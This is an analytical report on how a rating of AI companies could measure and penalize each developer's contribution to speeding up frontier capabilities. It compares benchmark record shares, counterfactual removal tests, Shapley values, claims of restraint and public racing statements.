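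If, for illustration, this rate of 5 points per doubling held for the whole period, the time horizon would have grown about 137-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A rater who counted doublings would get the same shares as before, but one who counted hours would give most of the credit to recent models, because each doubling adds more hours than all the earlier ones together. GPT-5.5 Pro would account for 38 percent of the progress instead of 10 percent, and the two o1 models for 6 percent instead of 36 percent.

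The table compares the shares under each method. All the figures are arithmetic on Epoch's scores.

| What the rater counts | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points since GPT-4 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| ECI points since GPT-5 | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| Number of records since GPT-4 | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| Hours of time horizon, converted from ECI | 81% | 14% | 5% |

Anthropic's share could be much larger on METR's measurements. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 293 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at 719. A rater who counted minutes would credit Anthropic with up to 59 percent of all progress by February 2026 for this one release (less if another company's model held the record in between). In ECI, the same release earned Anthropic less than one point because GPT-5.2 Pro was already close. METR's margins of error are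 wide for tasks this long, so the 59 percent figure is very rough.

Hours make sense if the danger from a model grows in proportion to how long it can work unsupervised. ECI is the better choice if a rater thinks each doubling of that time matters about equally, or cares about capabilities outside software. No choice of measure is neutral, so a rater should probably publish the shares under at least two, so that readers can see whether a company's position depends on the measure.

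### Close races and new models

Many of the gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch estimates Anthropic's model at 155.55 (plausible range 152.30 to 163.09) and OpenAI's at 155.85 (153.78 to 164.12). The table above credits Anthropic with 0.83 points because it counts Anthropic's model first. If it counted OpenAI's first, Anthropic would get nothing for that day, and its share of the total would fall from 9 percent to 6.

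Something similar happened in June. The news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the top spot with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, giving Anthropic the lead for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the scores Epoch published with its July analysis, Claude Fable 5 has 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29, so by those scores Anthropic set no record in June. Epoch recalculates every score whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so past scores can shift slightly. One more point would have raised Anthropic's share to about 11 or 12 percent.

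Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small. A rater could require a minimum margin, but that could credit one company with another's gains. With a 3-point minimum, the first model to qualify after GPT-4 would be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would get credit for all 4.18 points gained since GPT-4, although OpenAI's models contributed 1.92 of them. It seems better to count small gains, freeze the scores on one date each year, and publish a range for each company's share.

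Since then, Epoch has scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. This is 5.71 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, though the figures come from different editions and could be off by a point or so. If OpenAI is credited with the whole gain, the shares become 80 percent for OpenAI, 12 for Google and 8 for Anthropic.

But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. Suppose Fable 5.1 scored 164. Anthropic would then get 2.71 of the 5.71 points, and its share would be 14 percent. If Anthropic had released the same model a week later, it would have got none of those points. In a fast-moving field, a few days' difference in release dates can nearly double a company's share, even though the dates have little to do with how much the company advanced the frontier.

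The list is already out of date again, because Anthropic released a further upgrade on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but the two share the same underlying model, so a rater should count them once. Epoch scores a model only after it has results from at least four benchmarks, and a rater would do well to wait for independent results too. Even then, the records cover only what companies release, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

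### What the records leave out

A company can speed up the frontier without ever holding a record, and some of the ways it can do so are measurable. It can publish methods or whole models that others build on, buy huge numbers of chips, launch products that draw investors into the field, or train people who leave to found competitors.

Open models are the easiest case. Anyone can run and modify an open model because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored 152.72 on the ECI, more than 8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so Z.ai gets no credit for it in the table of records. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points.

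Others do build on these open models. DeepSeek, for instance, further trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on outputs from its own R1. A rater could use the same ECI scores to keep a second list of records for open models only. Epoch warns that developers of open models may optimize harder for benchmarks, so the true gap could be wider than four months. It is less clear that open models advance the frontier itself. They mainly help companies that are behind, though they may push the leaders to move faster.

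Epoch estimates how much computing power went into training some models. By its estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used about seven and a half times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Grok 4 set no record, so xAI received no capability contribution despite buying a very large amount of computing power. Large orders probably encourage chipmakers to expand, which would speed up everyone later, but they can also slow rivals in the meantime by leaving fewer chips for them. It is therefore uncertain whether a rater should treat greater use of computing power as speeding up the frontier or slowing it down. Epoch also lists no training figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, the models for which a rater would need one most. Listed companies report their capital spending, but this includes much more than training.

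Published methods may have mattered more than any single model. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Google gets no points for it, partly because it came years before GPT-4 and partly because a method has no benchmark score. A more recent example is DeepSeek's R1, which appeared in January 2025, five weeks after o1, and scored only 3 points lower. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

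A rater can count a paper's citations, but citations measure attention, and a paper on safety or testing can have thousands. Counting how many later record-setting models use a method would be more informative. Leading developers now disclose so little about training that outsiders could rarely do this with confidence. An expert panel could roughly assess the most important papers, but companies would have good grounds to dispute its judgments.

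The effect of products is even harder to score. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a version of GPT-3.5, and its success persuaded many investors and rival companies to put far more money into language models. A later version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 118, well below GPT-4. A rating based only on capability would therefore give the launch little weight, even though it probably did more than any other to start the current race. Revenue and funding rounds are at least partly public, but a rater could use them only to see how much money a company attracted, and would still need to know how much went to its competitors as a result.

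A rater can easily find out where a company's founders used to work, but it is harder to decide how that should affect the score. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's founders came from Google. If a rater credited OpenAI with Anthropic's records, OpenAI's share would rise from 77 to 86 percent, and by the same logic Google could be credited with part of OpenAI's. Penalizing a company for what its former employees do would also give it a reason to make leaving harder, including for people who want to leave because they think the company is being reckless.

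## What would have happened without the developer

OpenAI's models account for 77 percent of the frontier's rise since GPT-4, but without OpenAI the frontier could still have risen more than 23 percent as far, because other companies were building similar models at the same time. If a rival would have reached the same level a week later, OpenAI moved the date forward by a week, however many points its model added. A rater who wants to penalize acceleration needs to know how many days OpenAI moved the date, but nobody can observe that directly because the world without OpenAI never happened.

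### Taking one company out

A crude way to estimate the delay is to delete one company's models from the list, keep everyone else's release dates, and see how much later another company reaches each level. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12, 2024. The next record by another company was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, so without OpenAI that level would have arrived at most 194 days later. For o1, which OpenAI released on December 17, 2024, the same Google model gives a delay of at most 98 days.

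These figures are upper bounds because a list of records leaves out every model that didn't set one. In September 2026, Epoch AI updated its scores for all the models it covers, which allows a tighter estimate. DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, set no record because o1 was already out, but it beat both of OpenAI's September models. Counting R1 cuts the 194 days to 130. The delay for o1 rises slightly to 104 days because Gemini 2.5 Pro's date is six days later in the new data.

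The table shows the results of this removal test for some of the records in the September data. The fourth column gives the first model from another company to score at least as high.

| Company removed | Record | Released | Next to reach it | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
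| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-mini | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | None by September 1, 2026 | at least 84 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
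| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |

OpenAI set 13 records in these data, with a median delay of 104 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, set a record in the July scores but fell 0.09 points short of one in the September scores. This doesn't affect the test because OpenAI released a slightly stronger model the same day, so the delay is zero either way.

Tiny changes in the scores can change the measured delay a lot, however. In Epoch AI's July scores, xAI's Grok 4 tied with o3 at 147.10, so the delay before somebody matched o3 was 84 days. In the September scores, Grok 4 had 146.91 and o3 had 147.06, so Grok 4 no longer counted as a match and the delay rose to 216 days. That 0.15-point gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

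A rater can get a steadier figure by working out how much later each level of progress between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 would have arrived without a given company, then averaging the delays. The average delay is 52 days without OpenAI, 5 without Anthropic and 3 without Google. OpenAI's average is only half its median because rivals usually match most of a big jump well before they match all of it. The averages count only progress above GPT-4, so they leave out GPT-4's own lead of almost a year, and they count Claude Fable 5's lead only up to September 1, 2026.

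Google had a larger share of record points than Anthropic, but it is slightly behind in the removal test because OpenAI beat both of Google's records within about three weeks.

The test also limits how much a company can achieve by waiting. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, Anthropic would still have released a model at that level by June 9. OpenAI could therefore have slowed the public frontier by up to 47 days. By waiting longer, it would have lost customers without slowing the frontier any further.

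### Rivals copy and react

It is doubtful that DeepSeek would have released R1 on the same day if OpenAI had never built o1, as the removal test assumes. Other developers learned from OpenAI's first reasoning models how large the gains from reasoning could be. DeepSeek previewed its first reasoning model in November 2024, Google followed in December and Anthropic in February 2025, all within six months of o1-preview.

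This order doesn't prove that they copied OpenAI, since they may already have been working on the same idea. But whether they did greatly affects the answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If nobody else had discovered the method and the slower trend had continued, the industry would have reached o1's level around April 2026, about 16 months late rather than 104 days. That is an extreme assumption, because somebody else would probably have found the method sooner. To narrow the range, a rater would need to know when DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic started their own reasoning projects and how much they changed those projects after September 2024.

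Rivals also speed up when a competitor threatens them. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders feared for its search business and declared a "code red" (Goldman, 2025). In 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. According to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), Google's Gemini model matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks by that December. Google already had large AI teams, so it would have made some of this progress anyway, but probably not as quickly.

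OpenAI reacted in turn when DeepSeek released R1. A week later, on January 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). He added that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research roadmap (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*). OpenAI released o3-mini four days after the post, too soon for DeepSeek to have affected more than the date. OpenAI's next record, o3, came in April. Epoch AI dates its first publication to December 20, 2024, a month before R1, so DeepSeek may have brought o3's release forward but can't have prompted OpenAI to build it.

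The best-documented reaction followed Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that on December 1 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red, calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delaying work on agents and advertising. On December 9, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, as saying that a big part of the effort was to push on the rate at which the models improved. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and took back the lead.

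Gemini 3 is unlikely to have caused GPT-5.2, because nobody builds such a model in ten days. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that its timing was not directly related to the code red, but that the extra resources and focus had helped the launch. She had a reason to play down any sense of panic, but her account is plausible.

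A code red could have more effect on later models. OpenAI's best score rose about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and about 18 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. This apparent acceleration is modest and may be noise, because each of the later scores could be off by two or three points. OpenAI's release schedule as it stood on November 17 would be better evidence. Kahn and colleagues also mention earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so a rater could compare the schedules before and after each one.

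The removal test understates a company's effect on the frontier because other companies copy it and react to it. If Gemini 3 pushed OpenAI to move faster, then removing Google would also delay OpenAI's later models, so Google's average of 3 days is too low.

But the removal test may also overstate a company's effect. If Anthropic had never existed, its researchers, chips and customers would mostly have gone to other companies. In late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market and OpenAI had 27 percent (OpenAI disputes the figures, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic). Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had much of Anthropic's revenue to spend on their own models. The test therefore probably understates the effect of a company that introduces a new method, and may overstate the effect of one that competes mainly by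 using known methods well.

### Dividing the credit

Since companies depend on each other's work, a rater might give up on isolating each one's effect and try to divide the credit fairly. The standard tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, the rater imagines the companies joining the field one at a time and averages what each company adds when it joins, across every possible order.

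Imagine two companies, A and B. A alone would make some capability arrive 10 months earlier than if neither existed. B alone would make it arrive 8 months earlier, and the two together would make it arrive 12 months earlier.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 months | 2 months |
| B, then A | 4 months | 8 months |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 months | 5 months |

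For two companies the formula is:

A's Shapley value = ½ × (A alone) + ½ × (both together − B alone)

The values add up to 12 months, so they assign the whole acceleration to A and B. The removal test assigns only 4 months to A and 2 to B, which leaves half of the acceleration unassigned. But the removal test is the right measure of what A's absence would change, because without A the capability would have arrived 4 months later, not 7.

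The Shapley value can also understate a developer's effect. Suppose A alone would bring the capability forward by 2 months, B alone by none because it relies on A's published methods, and both together by 10. A's Shapley value is 6 months and B's is 4, but without A the capability would have arrived 10 months later.

Epoch's September data show the same problem. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been missing, the first model to reach o1's level would have been Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, so together the three companies brought that level forward by 204 days. The Shapley values are 146 days for OpenAI, 42 for Google and 16 for Anthropic. But removing Google or Anthropic alone wouldn't have changed the date, because OpenAI reached that level first.

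It may still be fair to give the other two companies some of the blame, since either would soon have reached that level if OpenAI hadn't. But that is a judgment about responsibility, and a rater can't use it to determine what would have happened.

Shapley values also require more counterfactuals than the removal test. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index can form 512 different groups, including the empty group and the full one. A rater would need to know how fast the frontier would have moved with only the companies in each group, but can observe only one of these cases. The calculation for o1 was possible only because it held every release date fixed, so it has the original problem too.

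### Claims of restraint

A company may also ask for credit for models it didn't release. Anthropic's best-known example is from 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* says that in the summer of that year, the company had about 50 staff and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the first version to the spring and says the company chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

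Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude before ChatGPT would "kick off an arms race", NDTV reported. He also called the decision not to release it then "very commercially expensive", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That cost is the strongest point in his favor. Anthropic needed investors at the time, and it passed up a chance to introduce the public to modern chatbots.

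Holding Claude back probably benefited the world less than what Anthropic gave up would suggest. If Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, holding it back from, say, July 2022 delayed the boom by about five months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The delay was shorter if a little-known startup's chatbot would have attracted less attention.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic delayed anything. They suspect that people at OpenAI heard how good Claude was and launched ChatGPT partly in response, though they have published no proof. If they are right, Anthropic helped start the race by building Claude, even though it tried to avoid one by not releasing it.

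A rater could settle much of this with documents from the time. Dated test results would show how Claude compared with what OpenAI had then, and minutes or memos would show whether Anthropic held Claude back for safety or because the company couldn't yet run a product for millions of people. Only OpenAI's internal messages from the autumn of 2022 could show whether Claude influenced the launch of ChatGPT.

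Another dispute concerns what Anthropic promised. Several people who talked to Amodei in the company's early years, reportedly including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to launch models that meaningfully advanced the frontier. As they understood it, Anthropic would build strong models for research but release only what a competitor had already matched. In early 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its peers on most common benchmarks. Critics accused the company of breaking its word or misleading people to win their support.

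Anthropic's defenders reply that there was no such promise. One employee recalls that before joining, he understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and never as a rule against advancing the state of the art. On this view, only the commitments in the company's published safety framework count. That framework limits scaling according to how good the company's safety measures are, and doesn't require it to stay behind anyone. Nobody has published a written promise from Anthropic not to advance the frontier.

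Epoch AI's scores at least show how Anthropic behaved. Claude 2, from July 2023, was almost 7 points below GPT-4, which fits the policy the investors described. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51, only 0.32 points above GPT-4, which had come out nearly a year earlier. The plausible range for Claude 3 Opus is about 122 to 129, so it may not have advanced the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then raised the record by 1.20 points and Claude Fable 5 by 0.77, while OpenAI's o1-mini alone raised it by 6.64.

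The critics therefore have a stronger case about what Anthropic told people than about how much it sped up the frontier, at least by this measure. Investor presentations, emails and notes from 2022 could show what Amodei said. Someone rating speed doesn't need them, though, because a broken promise is a matter of honesty and belongs in a practice score.

Critics also question whether Anthropic has shown restraint more recently. Mowshowitz grants that it sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. He also argues that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough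 to delay going public".

Neither critic estimates how much Anthropic's conduct moved the frontier. To give credit for restraint, a rater would need a list of the models a company finished but held back, with dates, test scores and the reasons the company recorded at the time. The rater would then have to ask, as for a release, how soon somebody else would have offered the same capability.

### Publishing a range

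A rater could publish a range of days for each company instead of an exact number, but it's unclear whether it could still rank the companies with ranges this wide.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's true effect could be anywhere from half to 4.6 times its average in the removal test. It could be as low as half because rivals would have picked up the company's staff and customers. The upper limit is the ratio of the 16 months to the 104 days in the o1 example.

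| Company | Average delay with rivals fixed | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 52 days | 26 days | 240 days |
| Anthropic | 5 days | 2 days | 21 days |
| Google | 3 days | 1 day | 12 days |

OpenAI's estimates range from under a month to eight months, but it still ranks first because its low estimate is above the other companies' high estimates. The rater couldn't rank Anthropic and Google against each other. If Claude Fable 5 doesn't count as a record, as in Epoch's July scores, their averages are almost the same. Companies that have never set a record, such as Meta and xAI, score zero.

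A rating can sometimes rank companies even when their ranges overlap, because many of the unknowns affect every company in a similar way. If rivals would have absorbed most of Anthropic's staff and customers, they would probably have absorbed most of Google's too. So it makes more sense to compare companies under the same assumptions than to compare one company's best case with another's worst.

Epoch AI recalculated its scores 500 times on resampled data to see how much its trends might vary. To account for uncertainty in the scores, a rater could run the removal test on each of the 500 versions and report how often Anthropic comes out above Google.

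This wouldn't cover the larger indirect effects. If Anthropic's work in 2022 prompted OpenAI to launch ChatGPT two months early, that alone could outweigh every figure in Anthropic's range. Google's publication of the transformer could likewise outweigh every figure in Google's range. Including such effects would make even OpenAI's first place uncertain, so the rater should say that the figures cover only direct effects on the public frontier.

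Within that limit, it would be more honest to group companies into broad bands than to rank them from one to nine. If a formula needs a single number, the rater could use the low estimate, so that a company doesn't lose points for days it may not have caused. OpenAI would then lose points for 26 days, Anthropic for two and Google for one, and it would be hard to justify giving Anthropic and Google different grades.

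## Scoring statements about racing to AGI

A rater could take points off for racing statements, in which a company or its leaders say publicly that they aim to reach AGI or superintelligence, or to reach it first. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most things a person can do, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses people. The rater could score these statements by reading them, without having to estimate how much later the frontier would have advanced without the company, which nobody can observe.

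None of the three ratings of safety practices has an indicator for such statements. The Future of Life Institute comes closest, because it gives companies credit for calling for restraint and warning about the dangers.

### What the Future of Life Institute records

One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter from October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company's leaders acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often and how specifically they talk about it. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded, along with each company's grade for information sharing, the domain that includes both indicators.

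| Company | Signed the statement | Leaders on extreme risk | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 staff, no leaders | Frequent and increasingly sharp warnings | B+ |
| OpenAI | 4 staff, no leaders | Some warnings, more optimistic over time | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 5 staff, no leaders | DeepMind's leaders warn regularly, Google's don't | B- |
| Meta | Nobody | Long muted, more since 2025 | D+ |
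| Z.ai | Chief executive | Leaders engage, official communications don't | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nobody | Rarely mention it | D |
| xAI | Nobody | Elon Musk warns, official communications don't | D |
| DeepSeek | Nobody | Chief executive rarely speaks in public | D- |
| Mistral | Nobody | Chief executive dismisses it | D- |

Peng Zhang of Z.ai is the only chief executive who signed, and his company still got a D. If a reviewer weighted the domain's ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on the statement would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07, which is too little to influence anyone's behavior. The institute also describes the statement as its own, so a company can earn this credit only by supporting its rater's campaign.

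Deducting points for racing statements would rank companies very differently from the current index. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and says he doesn't believe in AGI. These statements lower Mistral's score in the current index, but Mistral would probably get full marks under the new rule, because Mensch is unlikely to say he will be first to build something he doesn't believe in. Meta would lose points for naming its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

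Most cases are harder to classify. William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, considers a company to be racing if it justifies doing something that would otherwise be bad for the world on the grounds that the world is better off if it wins than if a rival does. By this definition, "you can't do safety from second place" is a racing statement, although it doesn't mention AGI. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, attributes the comment to Anthropic in a list that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Altman's prediction that by the end of 2028 data centers could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do is only a forecast, since someone who wanted to slow down could also make it.

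Even simple facts about what a company has said can be disputed. The institute lists OpenAI in its evidence sheet as having no public stance on SB 53, a California AI safety law, but says in its summary of the reviewers' comments that OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI had written to the governor asking California not to add requirements of its own, and people can reasonably differ over whether that is opposition. A rater would need written rules, two people applying them separately, and a cutoff date. Altman's score, for example, would depend heavily on how far back the rater looked, because he asked the Senate for federal licensing of AI in 2023 but told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

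### Does talk speed up the race?

Statements are at least easy to collect, and the institute's staff already gather them from blog posts, interviews and testimony. The statements may also do harm themselves. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race creates risks beyond those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, adds that companies that see their competitors as enemies are less likely to take precautions or talk to each other, even if the race began only as talk.

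Suppose a company is considering a three-month delay for extra testing. It values the testing at $400 million. The delay would cost it $100 million in sales if no rival releases a better model during that time, and $1 billion if one does. If the company puts the chance of such a release at 30 percent, the expected cost is $370 million, so it delays. Then a rival's chief executive announces that he will reach AGI first. The company raises its estimate to 40 percent, which raises the expected cost to $460 million, so it skips the testing.

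The statement matters here only because the company was close to the tipping point of a one-in-three chance. If it had already put the chance at 80 percent, it would have skipped the testing anyway. The leading developers are probably above the tipping point most of the time. A record on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so they have reason to think a rival may release something within three months even without hearing a speech.

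The documented reactions support this, since Google and OpenAI declared their code reds in response to products (ChatGPT and Gemini 3, respectively). The evidence is better that companies' beliefs about rivals matter, whatever those beliefs are based on. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. But Kaplan could also see his competitors' models, so it's unclear how much of this belief came from what they said.

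Race talk may have more effect on governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use talk of an arms race with China to hold back regulation at home and reduce international agreements to toothless statements of principle. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 Senate hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. If this is right, racing statements speed up AI development partly by removing legal obstacles. But a rating of companies would not deter Cruz, and it would miss a company that left the race talk to politicians and lobbied quietly for the same result.

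### Companies may simply stop talking

A company can easily avoid a penalty on statements about racing to AGI by telling its executives to talk about "useful AI systems" instead, without changing its plans.

Climate targets are the closest measured parallel. In 2022, South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy, surveyed 1,200 large companies that had pledged to reach net-zero emissions. Of these, 23 percent did not plan to publicize their science-based targets, the more detailed goals meant to help them keep the pledge (Carrier Management, 2022). South Pole suggested that these companies might fear media scrutiny, criticism from campaigners and lawsuits, according to Ecotextile News.

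South Pole later surveyed more than 1,400 companies. About 70 percent of them were deliberately hiding their climate goals to comply with new regulations and avoid scrutiny, TriplePundit reports. They were still pursuing the goals, since three-quarters told South Pole they were spending more than before on cutting emissions, according to Grist. Green Lodging News reports that 81 percent of those surveyed thought communicating about net zero was good for their bottom line. The greenest companies were the most likely to keep quiet, and 88 percent of those in environmental services did so.

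This evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies described their own behavior, and South Pole sells climate advice and carbon offsets, so it has an interest in companies talking about their climate plans. The two surveys also asked different questions, so the increase from 23 to 70 percent does not establish a trend. The NewClimate Institute considers the idea of "greenhushing" a distraction. It thinks companies are talking less partly because regulators and standard setters have cracked down on misleading claims, and it welcomes that. In March 2024, for instance, the main body that approves such targets removed more than 200 companies' unsubstantiated net-zero commitments from its list.

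The same disagreement would arise over AI companies. If statements about racing do harm by frightening rivals and legislators, the rater wants companies to stay silent. But silence leaves outsiders worse informed if the statements are useful mainly as evidence of how fast a company intends to go. Rivals seem to respond mostly to products, so the loss of evidence would probably outweigh the harm prevented.

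A company can say little about AGI in public while investing heavily in building it. DeepSeek's chief executive rarely speaks in public, and Reuters has reported that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so DeepSeek would get an excellent score for its statements. But the Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in the index because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research", even though it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

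A penalty would also discourage warnings, because executives tend to issue warnings and announce ambitions together. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. He has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 percent, and the odds of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a decade at 90 to 95 percent. He can't give the warning convincingly without forecasting the technology his own company is building. If every such remark lowered Anthropic's score, its lawyers would advise him to stop making them, and the public would lose one of its better sources on what the leading companies expect.

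### Words and conduct in 2026

A company can also endorse restraint and build just as fast. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 eight months after its chief executive signed the call for a ban. Wanting a ban for everyone is consistent with competing until it comes, so his signature is very weak evidence of how fast Z.ai will go.

The more serious test came in 2026, when Anthropic changed its promise to pause. In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it replaced its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it explicitly does not promise to follow alone. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the result as a "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do.

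The reviewers found similar changes at three other companies. OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta retreated from its own pause commitments. Kaplan's reasoning probably applies to all four companies. If one company pauses while the others continue, safety improves little and the company that paused falls far behind. But this was just as true in 2023, when a pause seemed far away and promising one required no sacrifice.

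While weakening these promises, the same companies started to call for a collective slowdown. Within days of each other in June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but neither offered to move first. The institute points out that the proposals also don't specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. In September, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His counterparts at DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined the call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

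Ten days after that essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) also quotes the company's draft prospectus for investors, which called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The timing of the Opus release proves little, because Anthropic must have trained the model well before Amodei published the essay. He had also asked for the industry to slow down together, and the only step he had committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. He has since said that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The prospectus is stronger evidence, because it describes rapid releases as a condition of the business.

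Karpf expects Anthropic to revise Amodei's proposals whenever they get in its way. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock concludes that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Amodei also pointed to actions when he answered similar criticism from Calvin, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, so the two sides mainly disagree about which actions are typical of Anthropic.

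The institute reached much the same conclusion about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, writing that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, talks regularly about extreme risks, while a trade association that counts Google among its members opposed an AI safety bill in Illinois. OpenAI endorsed the same bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman also co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation". OpenAI says it doesn't fund such groups itself. A rater who counted only statements would credit DeepMind and OpenAI for their support of safety and overlook the opposition to regulation from groups linked to them.

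### Scoring only statements that bind

Scoring statements could still work if the rating ignored speeches and counted only statements that a company would face serious consequences for breaking, such as published conditions for pausing or claims in securities filings.

Saunders thinks a company that is racing should write down its conditions for stopping, such as having a large enough lead. A rater could ask what would trigger the stop, which work would stop, who would decide, when it would end, and whether it depends on competitors. Each answer could earn up to two points. A company with a clear unilateral promise might score 8 out of 10, then fall to 3 after making the promise conditional on its rivals, while a company that never promised anything would score 0.

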